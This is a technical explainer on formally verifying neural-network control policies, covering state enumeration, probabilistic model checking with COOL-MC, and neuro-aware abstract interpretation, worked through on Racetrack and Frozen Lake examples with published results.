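Worst-case analysis works best when engineers know how large a disturbance can be but not how often it occurs. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) applies it to small errors in a controller's output, checking whether the system stays safe for every error up to a certain size. An existing safety condition for adaptive cruise control did not tolerate such errors, so the researchers modified it and proved the new version safe. They then used their error bounds to build controllers that calculate with rounded numbers.

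Probabilities are more useful when safety can't be guaranteed in the worst case, as with a vehicle whose brakes may fail every time. But someone has to measure them first, under conditions that match those in which the vehicle will operate.

### Counting paths and counting states

Christakis and colleagues argue that noise makes it intractable to verify Racetrack by checking every execution path. With two outcomes per step, there are 2⁵⁰ paths after 50 steps. If network noise allows three accelerations in every step, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer that checked a billion paths per second would need 13 days for 2⁵⁰ paths and about 23 million years for 3⁵⁰. These figures are upper limits, since many executions end early and some states have no noise.

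However, a proof can merge paths that meet in the same state, because they have the same possible continuations. Suppose a vehicle starts in cell 0 of the corridor with speed 3, and od = 3. If braking fails, works, works and then fails, the vehicle moves through cells 3, 5, 6 and 7. If braking works, fails, fails and then works, it moves through cells 2, 4, 6 and 7. Both paths end in state (7, 1) after four steps, so a verifier needs to examine what follows only once.

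The cost of this approach depends on the number of states, which is much smaller. The paper by Christakis and colleagues does not give this number, but the rules of Racetrack are enough for an upper limit. A vehicle that starts at rest gains at most 1 unit of speed per step in each direction. To reach speed v, it has to travel at least

1 + 2 + … + v = v(v + 1)/2

cells in that direction. On the smallest map, with 12 × 35 cells, a vehicle can travel at most 34 cells lengthwise. It can therefore reach speed 7, which takes 28 cells, but not speed 8, which takes 36. Across the map it can travel at most 11 cells, which is enough for speed 4 but not for speed 5. Counting both directions of travel, there are 15 possible speeds lengthwise (−7 to 7) and 9 across (−4 to 4). The number of combinations of position and velocity is at most

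420 × 15 × 9 = 56,700.

Only 233 of the 420 cells are neither obstacles nor goals, which lowers the limit to about 31,000. The same calculation gives 222,750 combinations for barto-big and 726,750 for ring, with obstacles included.

This estimate is valid only if position and velocity make up the whole state. The network also receives distances, but these add no new states. The model by Gros and colleagues adds two yes-or-no variables, which record whether the vehicle has crashed or reached a goal, and the run ends when either becomes true. The program also counts its steps. If a verifier treats the same position and velocity at different steps as different states, the limit rises by a factor of 51, to just under 3 million.

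The start speed also matters. Gros and colleagues start their vehicles at rest, while Christakis and colleagues do not state a start speed. If vehicles could start with a speed of up to 2 in each direction, the limit for the smallest map would rise only to 64,260.

Noise does not change these limits, because environment noise leaves the velocity unchanged and network noise can only result in one of the same nine accelerations. Either kind of noise can make more of the 56,700 combinations reachable, but cannot add new ones.

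The claim about paths is therefore correct, but it does not show that exhaustive verification is impossible. Christakis and colleagues also write that the number of reachable states grows exponentially with the number of loop iterations. That cannot be true for all 50 steps on these maps, because a number that doubled every step would exceed 56,700 by step 16. An ordinary computer can list every reachable state of this benchmark, with or without noise.

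The best reply is that the method is meant for programs whose states cannot be listed. Christakis and colleagues use Racetrack as a simplified example of a program that depends on a neural network, and they say explicitly that their contribution is not about verifying it. They want an analysis that also works for larger programs.

Such an analysis would be useful because even modest changes to Racetrack can greatly increase the number of combinations. Gros and colleagues enlarge their maps by replacing each cell with N × N smaller ones. The number of positions grows with N², and the top speed in each direction grows roughly with the square root of N, so the number of combinations grows roughly with N³. For N = 10, the limit for barto-big would be about 237 million. Adding a second vehicle to the smallest map would square the number of combinations, to about 3.2 billion. If positions could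 take any value instead of only whole numbers, it would be impossible to list them all.

The Racetrack experiments can therefore show that a combined analysis of program and network works. They cannot show that Racetrack needs one.

### What noise does make harder

Noise makes verification harder in more modest ways, most directly by adding reachable states for a verifier to check. In the corridor, their number rises from three without noise to eight with od = 2.

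Noise also widens the sets of states that an analysis has to handle together. After one noisy step in the corridor, the vehicle may be at (7, 1) or (8, 2). An analysis that uses ranges of cells and speeds would describe these two states as "cell 7 or 8, speed 1 or 2", which also includes (7, 2), a state the vehicle never enters. With od = 2, noise can occur in cell 7, so the analysis has to consider a move from (7, 2) to (9, 2), followed by a crash. This is a false alarm, since the corridor is safe with od = 2. With od = 3, the same description is precise enough for a proof, because the vehicle always brakes in cell 7.

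A wider set is also more likely to contain states in which the policy chooses different actions. Each additional action leads to more states in the next step, which widens the set further.

Noise also makes some start states unsafe. With od = 1, no analysis, however precise, can prove the corridor safe, because the vehicle really can crash. When Christakis and colleagues lowered od on their maps, they could prove fewer start cells safe. Some of the lost cells may have become unsafe and others may be false alarms, but the maps show both in red.

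## Visiting every reachable state

If a system has few enough states, a computer can determine whether it is safe by visiting every state the system can reach. This method, called *explicit enumeration*, uses no over-approximation, so every crash it finds can happen in the system as specified.

### The procedure

The search keeps a set of visited states and a waiting list of states it still has to examine. Both begin with the allowed start states. For Racetrack with environment noise, it works as follows:

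```
 1  visited ← all start states
 2  waiting ← all start states
 3  while waiting is not empty
 4      take the oldest state s out of waiting
 5      actions ← {policy(s)}
 6      if noise can occur in s, add 0 to actions
 7      for each action in actions
 8          t ← move(s, action)
 9          if the move hits an obstacle, report a crash and stop
10          if the move reaches a goal, go on to the next action
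11          if t is not in visited, add t to visited and to waiting
12  report that no crash is reachable
```

Line 5 runs the network on a single state. Lines 6 to 8 produce every successor that the noise permits, and line 11 discards duplicates. For network noise, lines 5 and 6 would instead collect every acceleration whose confidence exceeds the threshold ε. Running the network on one state at a time gives exact confidence values, so the search doesn't need intervals, which can overstate a policy's uncertainty. The search's rounding also matches the vehicle's, provided the vehicle runs the same software on the same kind of hardware.

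In the corridor with od = 2, noise can occur in cells 0 to 7. The search starts with (6, 2) and examines these states in order:

| State | Successor if braking works | Successor if noise cancels the action | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | (7, 1) | (8, 2) | (7, 1), (8, 2) |
| (7, 1) | (7, 0) | (8, 1) | (7, 0), (8, 1) |
| (8, 2) | (9, 1) | no noise here | (9, 1) |
| (7, 0) | (7, 0) | (7, 0) | none |
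| (8, 1) | (8, 0) | no noise here | (8, 0) |
| (9, 1) | (9, 0) | no noise here | (9, 0) |
| (8, 0) | (8, 0) | no noise here | none |
| (9, 0) | (9, 0) | no noise here | none |

The waiting list is now empty. The vehicle can reach eight states and no move hits the wall, so the corridor is safe.

This proof holds for any number of steps, not only 50, because the eight states include the start state and every step from one of them leads to one of the eight. "The vehicle is in one of these eight states" is therefore an inductive invariant, which the search found without human help.

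If the search finds a crash, it can return the route that led there, as long as it has recorded the state from which it first reached each new state. With od = 1, for example, it returns the route from (6, 2) through (8, 2) into the wall. Line 4 takes the oldest state first, so no other crash happens in fewer steps.

With a small change, a single search can find every start state on a Racetrack map that is safe from crashes. The program records each crash and continues instead of stopping at the first one. It then follows the recorded moves backwards from the crashes and marks every state that can lead to one. A start state can lead to a crash if and only if it is marked.

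### Checking that the vehicle arrives

To check whether the vehicle reaches a goal in time, the program keeps a separate set of states for each step, because a single set of visited states does not record when the vehicle enters each one. S₀ contains the start states, and Sₖ₊₁ contains the successors of all states in Sₖ, except those where the move reached a goal.

If any move hits an obstacle, the property fails. If one of the sets up to S₅₀ is empty, every execution has reached a goal. If S₅₀ still contains a state, at least one execution has not reached one within the limit.

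Suppose cell 8 of the corridor is a goal and od = 2. From (6, 2), a failed braking action takes the vehicle to the goal, so S₁ contains only (7, 1). From there, another failure would take it to the goal, so S₂ contains only (7, 0). The vehicle then stays one cell short of the goal, so all later sets are the same and the property fails. If cell 7 were the goal, both possible first moves would touch it, S₁ would be empty and the property would hold.

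The same state can appear in many of these sets, but the program can store the policy's action for each state, so it needs to run the network only once per state.

### Calculating the probability of a crash

If each outcome of the noise has a known probability, the program can store these probabilities with the moves it finds. The result is a Markov chain. Let x(s) be the probability that a vehicle in state s eventually crashes. It is 1 for a crash and 0 for any state from which no crash is reachable. For every other state,

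x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all successors s′.

Suppose noise can occur everywhere in the corridor and sets the acceleration to zero with probability 0.1. A vehicle at rest stays at rest, so x is 0 for (7, 0), (8, 0) and (9, 0). The other values follow by working backwards from the wall:

- x(9, 1) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1
- x(8, 1) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01
- x(8, 2) = 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.19
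- x(7, 1) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001
- x(6, 2) = 0.9 · 0.001 + 0.1 · 0.19 = 0.0199

The vehicle therefore crashes in just under 2% of runs, as the earlier formula 2q² − q⁴ also gives for q = 0.1.

The rule about states that cannot lead to a crash is necessary because the general equation for (7, 0) reduces to x = x, which is true of any number.

Working backwards is possible here because a moving vehicle never returns to an earlier state. When a system can return to earlier states, the program needs another method. It can solve the equations together, or it can set x to 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else and apply the equations to all states repeatedly. After k rounds, x(s) is the probability of a crash within k steps. For the corridor's start state, the first four rounds give 0, 0.01, 0.019 and 0.0199, after which the value no longer changes. In larger systems the values may only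 approach the answer, so a small numerical error remains.

### COOL-MC

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that applies this method to trained policies. The tool uses the model checker Storm, which its developers describe as easy to combine with other software through Python (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*).

The user supplies a trained policy, a property and an MDP. The MDP is written in PRISM, a language for describing a system through variables and rules for changing them. The property is a formula about probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot does not collide before it reaches the goal".

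COOL-MC then builds the Markov chain one state at a time. Whenever Storm reaches a new state, it calls the policy, receives an action and adds only the states that action can lead to. Once the chain is complete, Storm calculates the probability that the property holds.

Users can train the policy on the PRISM model or in OpenAI Gym, a library of practice environments. COOL-MC does not check that a Gym environment and the PRISM model follow the same rules. If they differ, the result applies to the PRISM model.

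### Frozen Lake

One of the tool's test cases is Frozen Lake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a frisbee. The map is a 4 × 4 grid, with cells numbered 0 to 15 from left to right and top to bottom. The agent starts in cell 0, the frisbee is in cell 15, and cells 5, 7, 11 and 12 are holes.

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. An agent that tries to move down, for example, may go down, left or right, but never up. If a move would take it off the map, it stays where it is.

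Gross and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 128 neurons for 100,000 rounds of the game. The full MDP has 17 states (the 16 cells and an end state) and 152 transitions. The trained policy's Markov chain has 14 states and 34 transitions. COOL-MC built this chain in a quarter of a second and calculated that the agent falls into the water with probability 0.18.

The example is small enough to check by hand. The following policy reproduces the published state counts and probabilities:

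| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: left | 1: up | 2: up | 3: up |
| 4: left | 5: hole | 6: left | 7: hole |
| 8: up | 9: down | 10: left | 11: hole |
| 12: hole | 13: right | 14: down | 15: frisbee |

Many of these actions look odd because the policy uses the slipping. In cell 0, trying to move left is safe, since the agent can only stay where it is or slip down to cell 4. The only dangerous cell is 6, which has holes to its left and right. Trying to move up or down there would lead into a hole two thirds of the time, compared with one third for trying to move left. The agent never reaches holes 7, 11 and 12, which is why the chain has three states fewer than the MDP.

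Let hₙ be the probability of falling into the water from cell n. From cells 0 to 4 and cell 8, the agent always gets to cell 9 safely in the end, so these cells all have the value h₉. The remaining equations are

h₉ = (h₁₃ + h₉ + h₁₀)/3,

h₁₀ = (h₉ + h₆ + h₁₄)/3,

h₆ = (1 + h₉ + h₁₀)/3,

h₁₃ = (h₁₄ + h₉ + h₁₃)/3,

h₁₄ = (h₁₄ + h₁₃)/3.

Solving the equations gives h₉ = 3/17, or about 0.18. Here the agent can return to earlier cells, so the equations depend on one another and can't be solved just by working backwards.

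The policy is close to the best possible. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports that no policy can reach the frisbee with a probability above 0.822 when the intended move succeeds 33% of the time. The policy's best average score over 100 training rounds was only 0.56, probably because the agent was still choosing at least a tenth of its actions at random.

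### How much the policy reduces the work

Gross and colleagues tested the tool on several larger environments, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The savings varied widely.

| Environment | States in the full MDP | States under the policy | Transitions in the full MDP | Transitions under the policy | Time to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 s |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 s |
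| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 52 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 110 min |

In the taxi environment, a taxi has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. The policy keeps to a few sensible routes, so it reaches only 3% of the states. The tool showed that the taxi always completes two jobs and never runs out of fuel.

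In collision avoidance, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Each of the three can be in any of 100 positions, which makes 100³, or a million, combinations, and the policy's chain has that many states. The chain therefore has hardly fewer states than the full MDP, but it has only about a quarter of the transitions, because it includes one action per state instead of four. That reduction was enough for Storm to check the chain, whereas it ran out of memory on the full MDP.

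These figures also support the estimate that Racetrack is small enough to enumerate, with fewer than 730,000 combinations of position and velocity on its largest map.

In a later paper, also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, but Storm needed a chain of only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions to calculate the probability of a bridge failure. The tool took 51 seconds to find that this probability is 0.0355. The best possible policy would avoid failure. The deterioration rates are artificial, so these results are not estimates for real bridges.

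The size of the chain also depends on the property being checked, because the search doesn't need to continue past a state where the property is already decided. The tool needed only 5,174 states to find the probability that any bridge falls into poor condition.

A policy does not always reduce the number of reachable states. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a 717-state model of hospital treatment, and the trained policy reached every state. It reduced only the number of transitions, from 112,821 to 35,045.

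### Policies that choose at random

COOL-MC at first treated a policy that chooses its actions at random as if it always took the most likely one. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to cover every action with a probability above zero. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the chain's transition probabilities are

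P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all actions. For example, if a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving there.

Including a policy's less likely actions can reverse the verdict on its safety. In Crazy Climber, a simplified video game in which a climber has to avoid falling objects, Gross and Spieker found that the probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it could also take the others. This is probably because the property has no step limit, so even a rare mistake will happen if the game goes on long enough.

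The extension loses much of the saving. In all four tests, the chain had as many states as the full MDP, and for Crazy Climber the analysis took 1,313 seconds instead of 146. Storm checked the full MDP of that game in 0.4 seconds because it did not have to call a network. But that result is the highest collision probability any policy could have, so it does not describe the trained policy.

Network noise gives each possible action a probability, but COOL-MC can also handle a policy that allows several actions without probabilities. The result is a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm calculates the best and worst case. Gross and colleagues used this method for a taxi with an inexact fuel gauge. If the gauge cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the analysis allows every action that the policy would take at any of the three.

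### Why only reachable states count

Researchers often judge a policy by how often it chooses the right action, which can be misleading when some states are never reached and others lie on every route. Gross's work on weight-space programming shows the effect of both kinds of state. He had large language models write the weights of small policy networks without training, and then checked the networks with COOL-MC.

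Two taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, yet from the start state both completed their two jobs with probability 1. Another network had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. It did so with probability 1 until a language model edited it to correct its wrong decisions. The edits raised its share of optimal actions from 38% to 98%, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored it to 1.

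The proof covers only the states the search visits. Gross took six networks that always completed two jobs and checked them again with three. Two of the networks never completed the third job, because it involved states the first check had not reached.

### When the method fails

The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Collision avoidance has six coordinates, so its state count grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. Widening the grid from 10 to 12 cells triples the count. Each additional obstacle on the 10 × 10 grid would multiply it by up to 100.

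A large set of start states can cause the same problem. If a vehicle may start anywhere at any speed, the search has to visit all these states even if the policy would never enter most of them.

Continuous inputs usually rule the method out, even if the program stores them as rounded numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has about 4 billion possible bit patterns, and a pair has about 18 billion billion. Engineers can round such values to a coarse grid, but the proof then applies only to the rounded model.

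The search also needs the controller's complete state and a way to restart the controller from any state. Both can be difficult if the program relies on libraries whose inner workings are hidden. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) proposes testing such programs by running them repeatedly, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Leaving out part of the state can make the search unsound. Suppose the corridor's controller has a hidden timer that makes the vehicle accelerate after ten steps at rest. A search that records only position and speed reaches (7, 0) a second time, treats it as a duplicate and stops. The result is a verdict of "safe", although the vehicle later drives into the wall. The same problem arises with policies that depend on earlier inputs. COOL-MC accepts only memoryless policies, but users can add the relevant history to the state, which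 increases the number of states.

When the state is complete but there are too many states, the search runs out of memory or time and gives no verdict. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC built the chain in 110 minutes, but Storm then failed to check it. Any crash that an unfinished search has found is real, but if it has found none, the system may still be unsafe.

### Why the network's size matters little

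Enumeration runs the network without reasoning about its inner structure. A larger network takes longer to run but does not add possible states. This gives enumeration a major advantage over putting the network and its surroundings into a single formula, which worked only for small networks when Zhou and Tripakis tried it.

The bridge policy has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. Running it once takes about 800,000 multiplications, so running it on all 27,856 states takes about 22 billion, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

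The policy can even be a large language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) gave several models a written description of Frozen Lake and the agent's current cell, and asked for the next move. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

Four of the five models fell into the water with probability at least 0.96. The fifth, Mistral, never did, but it reached only four states, too few to get from the start to the frisbee. An agent that always tries to move up would produce the same result, because it would slide back and forth along the top row forever.

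The chain had 17 states for each of the four models that fell in, but the analysis took from 3 seconds to more than four hours. DeepSeek-R1 was the slowest even though it had the fewest parameters of the five, probably because it reasons at length before it answers.

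## Analysing the controller's code and the network together

Enumeration examines states one at a time, so it fails when a system has too many of them. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on sets of states instead. Christakis and colleagues use it to analyse the controller's C code and the policy's network together, in a method they call *neuro-aware program analysis*.

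### Running a program on sets of states

When a program runs normally, each variable holds one value. In abstract interpretation, each variable holds a description of a set of values, such as the interval [1, 2] for "any speed from 1 to 2". An *abstract domain* is a way of describing such sets, and intervals are one of the simplest. For each kind of statement, the domain has a *transfer function*, which takes the set of states before the statement and calculates a set of states after it.

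Suppose a vehicle in the corridor may start in any of the cells 0 to 3 with speed 2, and brakes once. The speed interval changes from [2, 2] to [1, 1], and adding this to the cell interval changes [0, 3] to [1, 4]. These two interval additions cover all four start states, and they would take no longer for four million start states in a longer corridor.

A transfer function is sound if its result includes every state that the statement can produce, even if it also includes impossible ones.

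At an if statement, the analysis follows both branches and then combines the results into one description that covers both, called the *join*. With noise in cell 6, for example, one branch takes the vehicle from (6, 2) to (7, 1) and the other takes it to (8, 2). The interval join is "cell 7 or 8, speed 1 or 2", which adds the impossible states (7, 2) and (8, 1). The *meet* keeps only what two descriptions have in common, which is useful when a condition such as "speed > 0" rules some states out.

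For a loop, the analysis runs the body once, joins the result with the previous set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The set is then a *fixed point*. Running the loop body from any state in the set leads back into the set, so "the state is in this set" is an inductive invariant, which the analysis has found automatically.

Some loops would need a great many rounds of analysis. For example, a step counter that starts at 0 gives [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2] and so on. To ensure the analysis ends, domains have a *widening* operation, which removes a bound that keeps moving and here gives [0, ∞). This result is sound but imprecise, and a second operation, *narrowing*, can recover some of the precision. The Racetrack loop runs only while the counter is below 50, so narrowing can reduce the range to [0, 50].

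Other domains describe sets more precisely than intervals do, but computing with them takes longer. The *polyhedra* domain uses linear inequalities that can involve several variables. The states (7, 1) and (8, 2) both satisfy the equation cell = speed + 6, so a polyhedron can describe them without adding any others.

### The call to the network

Christakis and colleagues analyse the controller with Crab, an abstract interpreter for LLVM bitcode. On its own, Crab must discard what it has recorded about the acceleration when it reaches the line that calls the policy, and allow any value. Their method replaces this step with a transfer function that runs a separate network analyser.

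Let d be the set of program states before the call o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ), where i₁ to iₙ are the network's inputs and o is its output. If d is empty, the program cannot reach the call and the result is also empty. Otherwise, the transfer function calculates

e = convert(project(d, i₁, …, iₙ)),

e′ = NN(e),

d′ = forget(d, o) ⊓ convert⁻¹(e′),

where NN is the network analyser, ⊓ is the meet, and d′ is the set of program states after the call. In words, the analysis does the following:

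1. It projects d onto the network's inputs, which removes variables such as the step counter.
2. It converts this set into a form that the network analyser accepts.
3. The network analyser calculates a set of outputs that covers every input in the set.
4. The analysis converts these outputs into a set of possible accelerations.
5. It deletes the old value of o from d and intersects the result with the new set.

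In the corridor without noise, the set after one step is "cell 7, speed 1, one step taken, acceleration −1". The projection keeps the cell and the speed. The network analyser finds that the policy can only brake at (7, 1), so the new acceleration is also −1, and the cell, speed and step count don't change. Crab then continues with the line that moves the vehicle. In the next iteration of the loop, it passes the resulting set, "cell 7, speed 0", to the network analyser.

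The conversions may enlarge a set, but they must not lose any of its members, because the proof could then miss a real action. Any network analysis that meets this requirement and returns a sound set of outputs would fit into the formula, whether or not it uses abstract interpretation.

### Bounding the outputs of a network

Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds up the results, and then adds a constant. Neurons in the hidden layers of the Racetrack policies then apply ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. To analyse a set of inputs, a tool calculates bounds for each neuron, layer by layer.

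A very small network can implement the corridor's braking policy. For speed v, let

h₁ = ReLU(v), h₂ = ReLU(v − 1),

brake = h₁ − h₂, keep = 0.5.

The vehicle takes the action with the higher score. At speed 0, the score for braking is 0, so the vehicle keeps its speed. At speeds 1 and 2, the score for braking is 1, so it brakes.

Suppose Crab passes on the range "speed 1 to 2". With intervals, h₁ lies in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], so the score for braking lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes values below 0.5, so the analyser cannot rule out that the vehicle keeps its speed. In fact, the policy brakes at both speeds. No single speed gives the lower bound of 0, because h₁ = 1 requires speed 1 and h₂ = 1 requires speed 2.

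DeepSymbol, one of the two network analysers in the study, avoids this error by keeping formulas as well as ranges. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, divide ReLU neurons into three kinds:

- If the neuron's input is never negative, ReLU has no effect, and the tool keeps the neuron's formula.
- If the input is never positive, the output is always 0.
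- If the input can have either sign, the tool introduces a new symbol for the output and records only its lower and upper bounds.

For speeds from 1 to 2, neither hidden neuron has a negative input. The tool therefore records h₁ = v and h₂ = v − 1. The score for braking is v − (v − 1) = 1, so braking is the only possible action.

For speeds 0 to 2, the input of h₂ ranges from −1 to 1. DeepSymbol replaces h₂ with a new symbol s between 0 and 1, so the score for braking becomes v − s. It bounds this score between −1 and 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. The looser bounds do no harm here, because the policy does use both actions in this range of speeds. In a deep network, though, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

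Eran, the other analyser, uses a domain called DeepPoly, which keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron. If a neuron's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output satisfies

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The right side is the straight line from 0 at x = l to u at x = u. DeepPoly uses either 0 or x as the lower bound, since ReLU(x) is never below either. For h₂, where x = v − 1, l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bound is v/2. The score for braking is then at least v − v/2 = v/2, which is never negative. If the tool uses the lower bound h₂ ≥ v − 1, the score is also at most 1, so the computed range is exact.

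Unrestricted polyhedra would be even more precise, but Yang and colleagues note that the computation needed to handle ReLU with them can grow exponentially, which makes them impractical for large networks.

Finally, the analysis turns the ranges of scores into a set of actions. An analyser can safely exclude an action if its highest possible score is below another action's lowest, provided there is no network noise. When there is noise, the analysis instead keeps every action whose highest possible score exceeds ε.

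Both network analysers originally checked *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input, such as an image, do not change the network's answer. They started from one image and a permitted amount of change. Christakis and colleagues added code that lets the analysers start from any set of inputs that Crab supplies.

### Keeping separate cases apart

A precise network analysis is of little use if the program analyser cannot store its result exactly. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with moves numbered 0 to 7. If the network analyser returns the set {1, 7}, an interval domain has to store it as [1, 7], which adds the moves 2 to 6. The numbers are only labels, so the added moves may have nothing in common with 1 or 7. For example, 1 could mean "brake", 7 "turn left" and 4 "accelerate".

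This loss prevented proofs on Racetrack, so the researchers used the Boxes domain, which Gurfinkel and Chaki introduced in *Boxes* (2010). A box gives one range for each variable. An element of the domain is a finite union of boxes, so the domain can represent {1, 7} exactly.

Boxes also avoid the false alarm that intervals raise in the corridor with od = 2, where noise can occur in cells 0 to 7. The table compares the two domains. It assumes that both analyses track the states after each number of steps separately, which the program's step counter makes possible, and that the network analyser finds that the policy always brakes at speeds 1 and 2.

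| Steps taken | Intervals | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 6, speed 2 | cell 6, speed 2 |
| 1 | cells 7–8, speeds 1–2 | cell 7, speed 1; or cell 8, speed 2 |
| 2 | cells 7–9, speeds 0–2 | cell 7, speed 0; or cells 8–9, speed 1 |
| 3 | possible crash | cells 7–9, speed 0 |
| 4 | | cells 7–9, speed 0 |

The interval analysis raises its false alarm because it includes the impossible state (7, 2), which separate boxes exclude. The noise in cell 7 then affects only a vehicle with speed 1, which reaches (8, 1) and can still stop. The set of states stops changing from the third step on, so the corridor is safe.

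Merging states does not always lose precision. In the last two rows of the Boxes column, one box covers three states without adding any impossible ones.

When a box covers several states, the analysis can still lose the information about which action the policy takes in each. In the box "cell 7, speed 0 or 1", for example, the program analyser must allow for braking at speed 0, which would move the vehicle back to cell 6. Splitting the box in two solves the problem, but splitting every box into single states amounts to enumeration with more work per state.

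The number of boxes can also grow quickly, often making a plain list of them too long to handle. Gurfinkel and Chaki therefore store them as a decision diagram, a branching series of questions such as "is the cell at most 7?" and "is the speed at most 1?". Identical parts of the diagram need to be stored only once. *Disjunctive Interval Analysis* (2021) proposes a different diagram for the same domain, which tends to be more compact.

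### Looking up the map

The controller stores the map in an array and reads it to check whether a cell holds an obstacle. The analysis must handle these lookups as carefully as the network call, because an imprecise result can place an obstacle where there is none.

Program analysers often summarise an array with one or a few descriptions. If one description covers the whole map, the analyser cannot distinguish free cells from obstacles, so it treats every move as a possible crash. Some analysers keep a separate description for each element, but they also lose precision when the index could refer to several elements.

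The compiler makes this worse by turning the two-dimensional map into a single long row of cells. On a map that is 12 cells wide, it calculates the position in this row as

index = 12 × row + column.

Suppose the vehicle is in row 3 or 4 and column 5 or 6. The four possible indices are 41, 42, 53 and 54. An interval analysis calculates the range 41 to 54, which includes ten other cells. If any of those ten is an obstacle, the analysis may report a crash.

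Christakis and colleagues solve both problems with a special transfer function for arrays that the program fills at the start and never changes, which has the same structure as the one for the network. The analysis lists every combination of row and column in the current set, looks up the array's value at each one, and converts the values back into the program analyser's domain. The row and column remain separate, so the analysis does not need to calculate an index.

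Their example uses an array with the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, at positions 0 to 7. The program reads a position between 0 and 6 and asserts that the value is below 13. A summary of the whole array gives the range [0, 13], which is too coarse to prove the assertion. The special transfer function looks up positions 0 to 6 and finds the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The interval domain stores them as [0, 8], which proves the assertion.

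The drawback is that the analysis lists concrete cells at every lookup. This is quick when the current set contains a few cells, but it would be slow if the set covered a large map, and it cannot work if positions have infinitely many possible values.

### Results on Racetrack

Christakis and colleagues report results for 26 variants of Racetrack. Their main experiments use well-trained networks, which on average collected more than 70% of the highest achievable reward over 100 runs from random start states.

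As a baseline, the researchers ran Crab without a network analyser. Every start cell on every map was red with both Boxes and polyhedra, so it proved nothing, even for cells next to a goal.

The combined analysis proved goal reachability for most start cells when the environment noise had od = 3, but for far fewer with network noise at ε = 0.25. The total number of start cells in the table is a count of the free cells on the printed maps.

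| Map | Start cells | Noise | Green cells, DeepSymbol | Green cells, Eran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barto-small | 233 | environment, od = 3 | 216 | 214 |
| barto-big | 549 | environment, od = 3 | 455 | 459 |
| ring | about 700 | environment, od = 3 | 499 | 485 |
| barto-small | 233 | network, ε = 0.25 | 170 | 181 |
| barto-big | 549 | network, ε = 0.25 | 109 | 131 |
| ring | about 700 | network, ε = 0.25 | 195 | 203 |

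Under environment noise, this is 93% of the start cells on barto-small, 83% on barto-big and about 70% on ring. Lowering od to 2 and then to 1 reduced the number of proved cells, but the paper shows these results only as coloured maps, without counts.

The drop under network noise is largest on barto-big, from 83% of the cells to 20% with DeepSymbol. The results do not show how much of this drop comes from an undecided policy and how much from wide bounds on the confidence values.

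Under environment noise, the two analysers produced similar numbers of green cells but differed more on blue cells, where the vehicle never crashes but may not reach a goal in time. On ring, DeepSymbol produced 6 blue cells and Eran 71. DeepSymbol proved crash avoidance for 505 cells (green plus blue) and Eran for 556.

This difference gives a minimum number of false alarms for DeepSymbol. Both analyses examined the same program and the same kind of noise, so if both are sound, a vehicle that Eran proved safe cannot crash. At least 51 of the cells that DeepSymbol marked red on ring are therefore safe from crashes, as are at least 4 on barto-small and at least 8 on barto-big. The real numbers may be higher, because Eran can also raise false alarms.

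A user can combine the results, since a sound proof from either analyser is enough. Christakis and colleagues suggest running several network analysers in parallel. If time is short, the user takes the first result. If proving safety matters more, the user waits for all the analysers to finish and counts a cell as safe if any of them proved it.

### Running times

The next table gives the average time for one start cell, with the share that the network analyser used in brackets.

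| Map | Noise | DeepSymbol | Eran |
|---|---|---|---|
| barto-small | environment, od = 3 | 15 min (30%) | 8 min (38%) |
| barto-big | environment, od = 3 | 19 min (16%) | 17 min (57%) |
| ring | environment, od = 3 | 12 min (27%) | 18 min (54%) |
| barto-small | network, ε = 0.25 | 16 min (37%) | 8 min (45%) |
| barto-big | network, ε = 0.25 | 13 min (21%) | 14 min (65%) |
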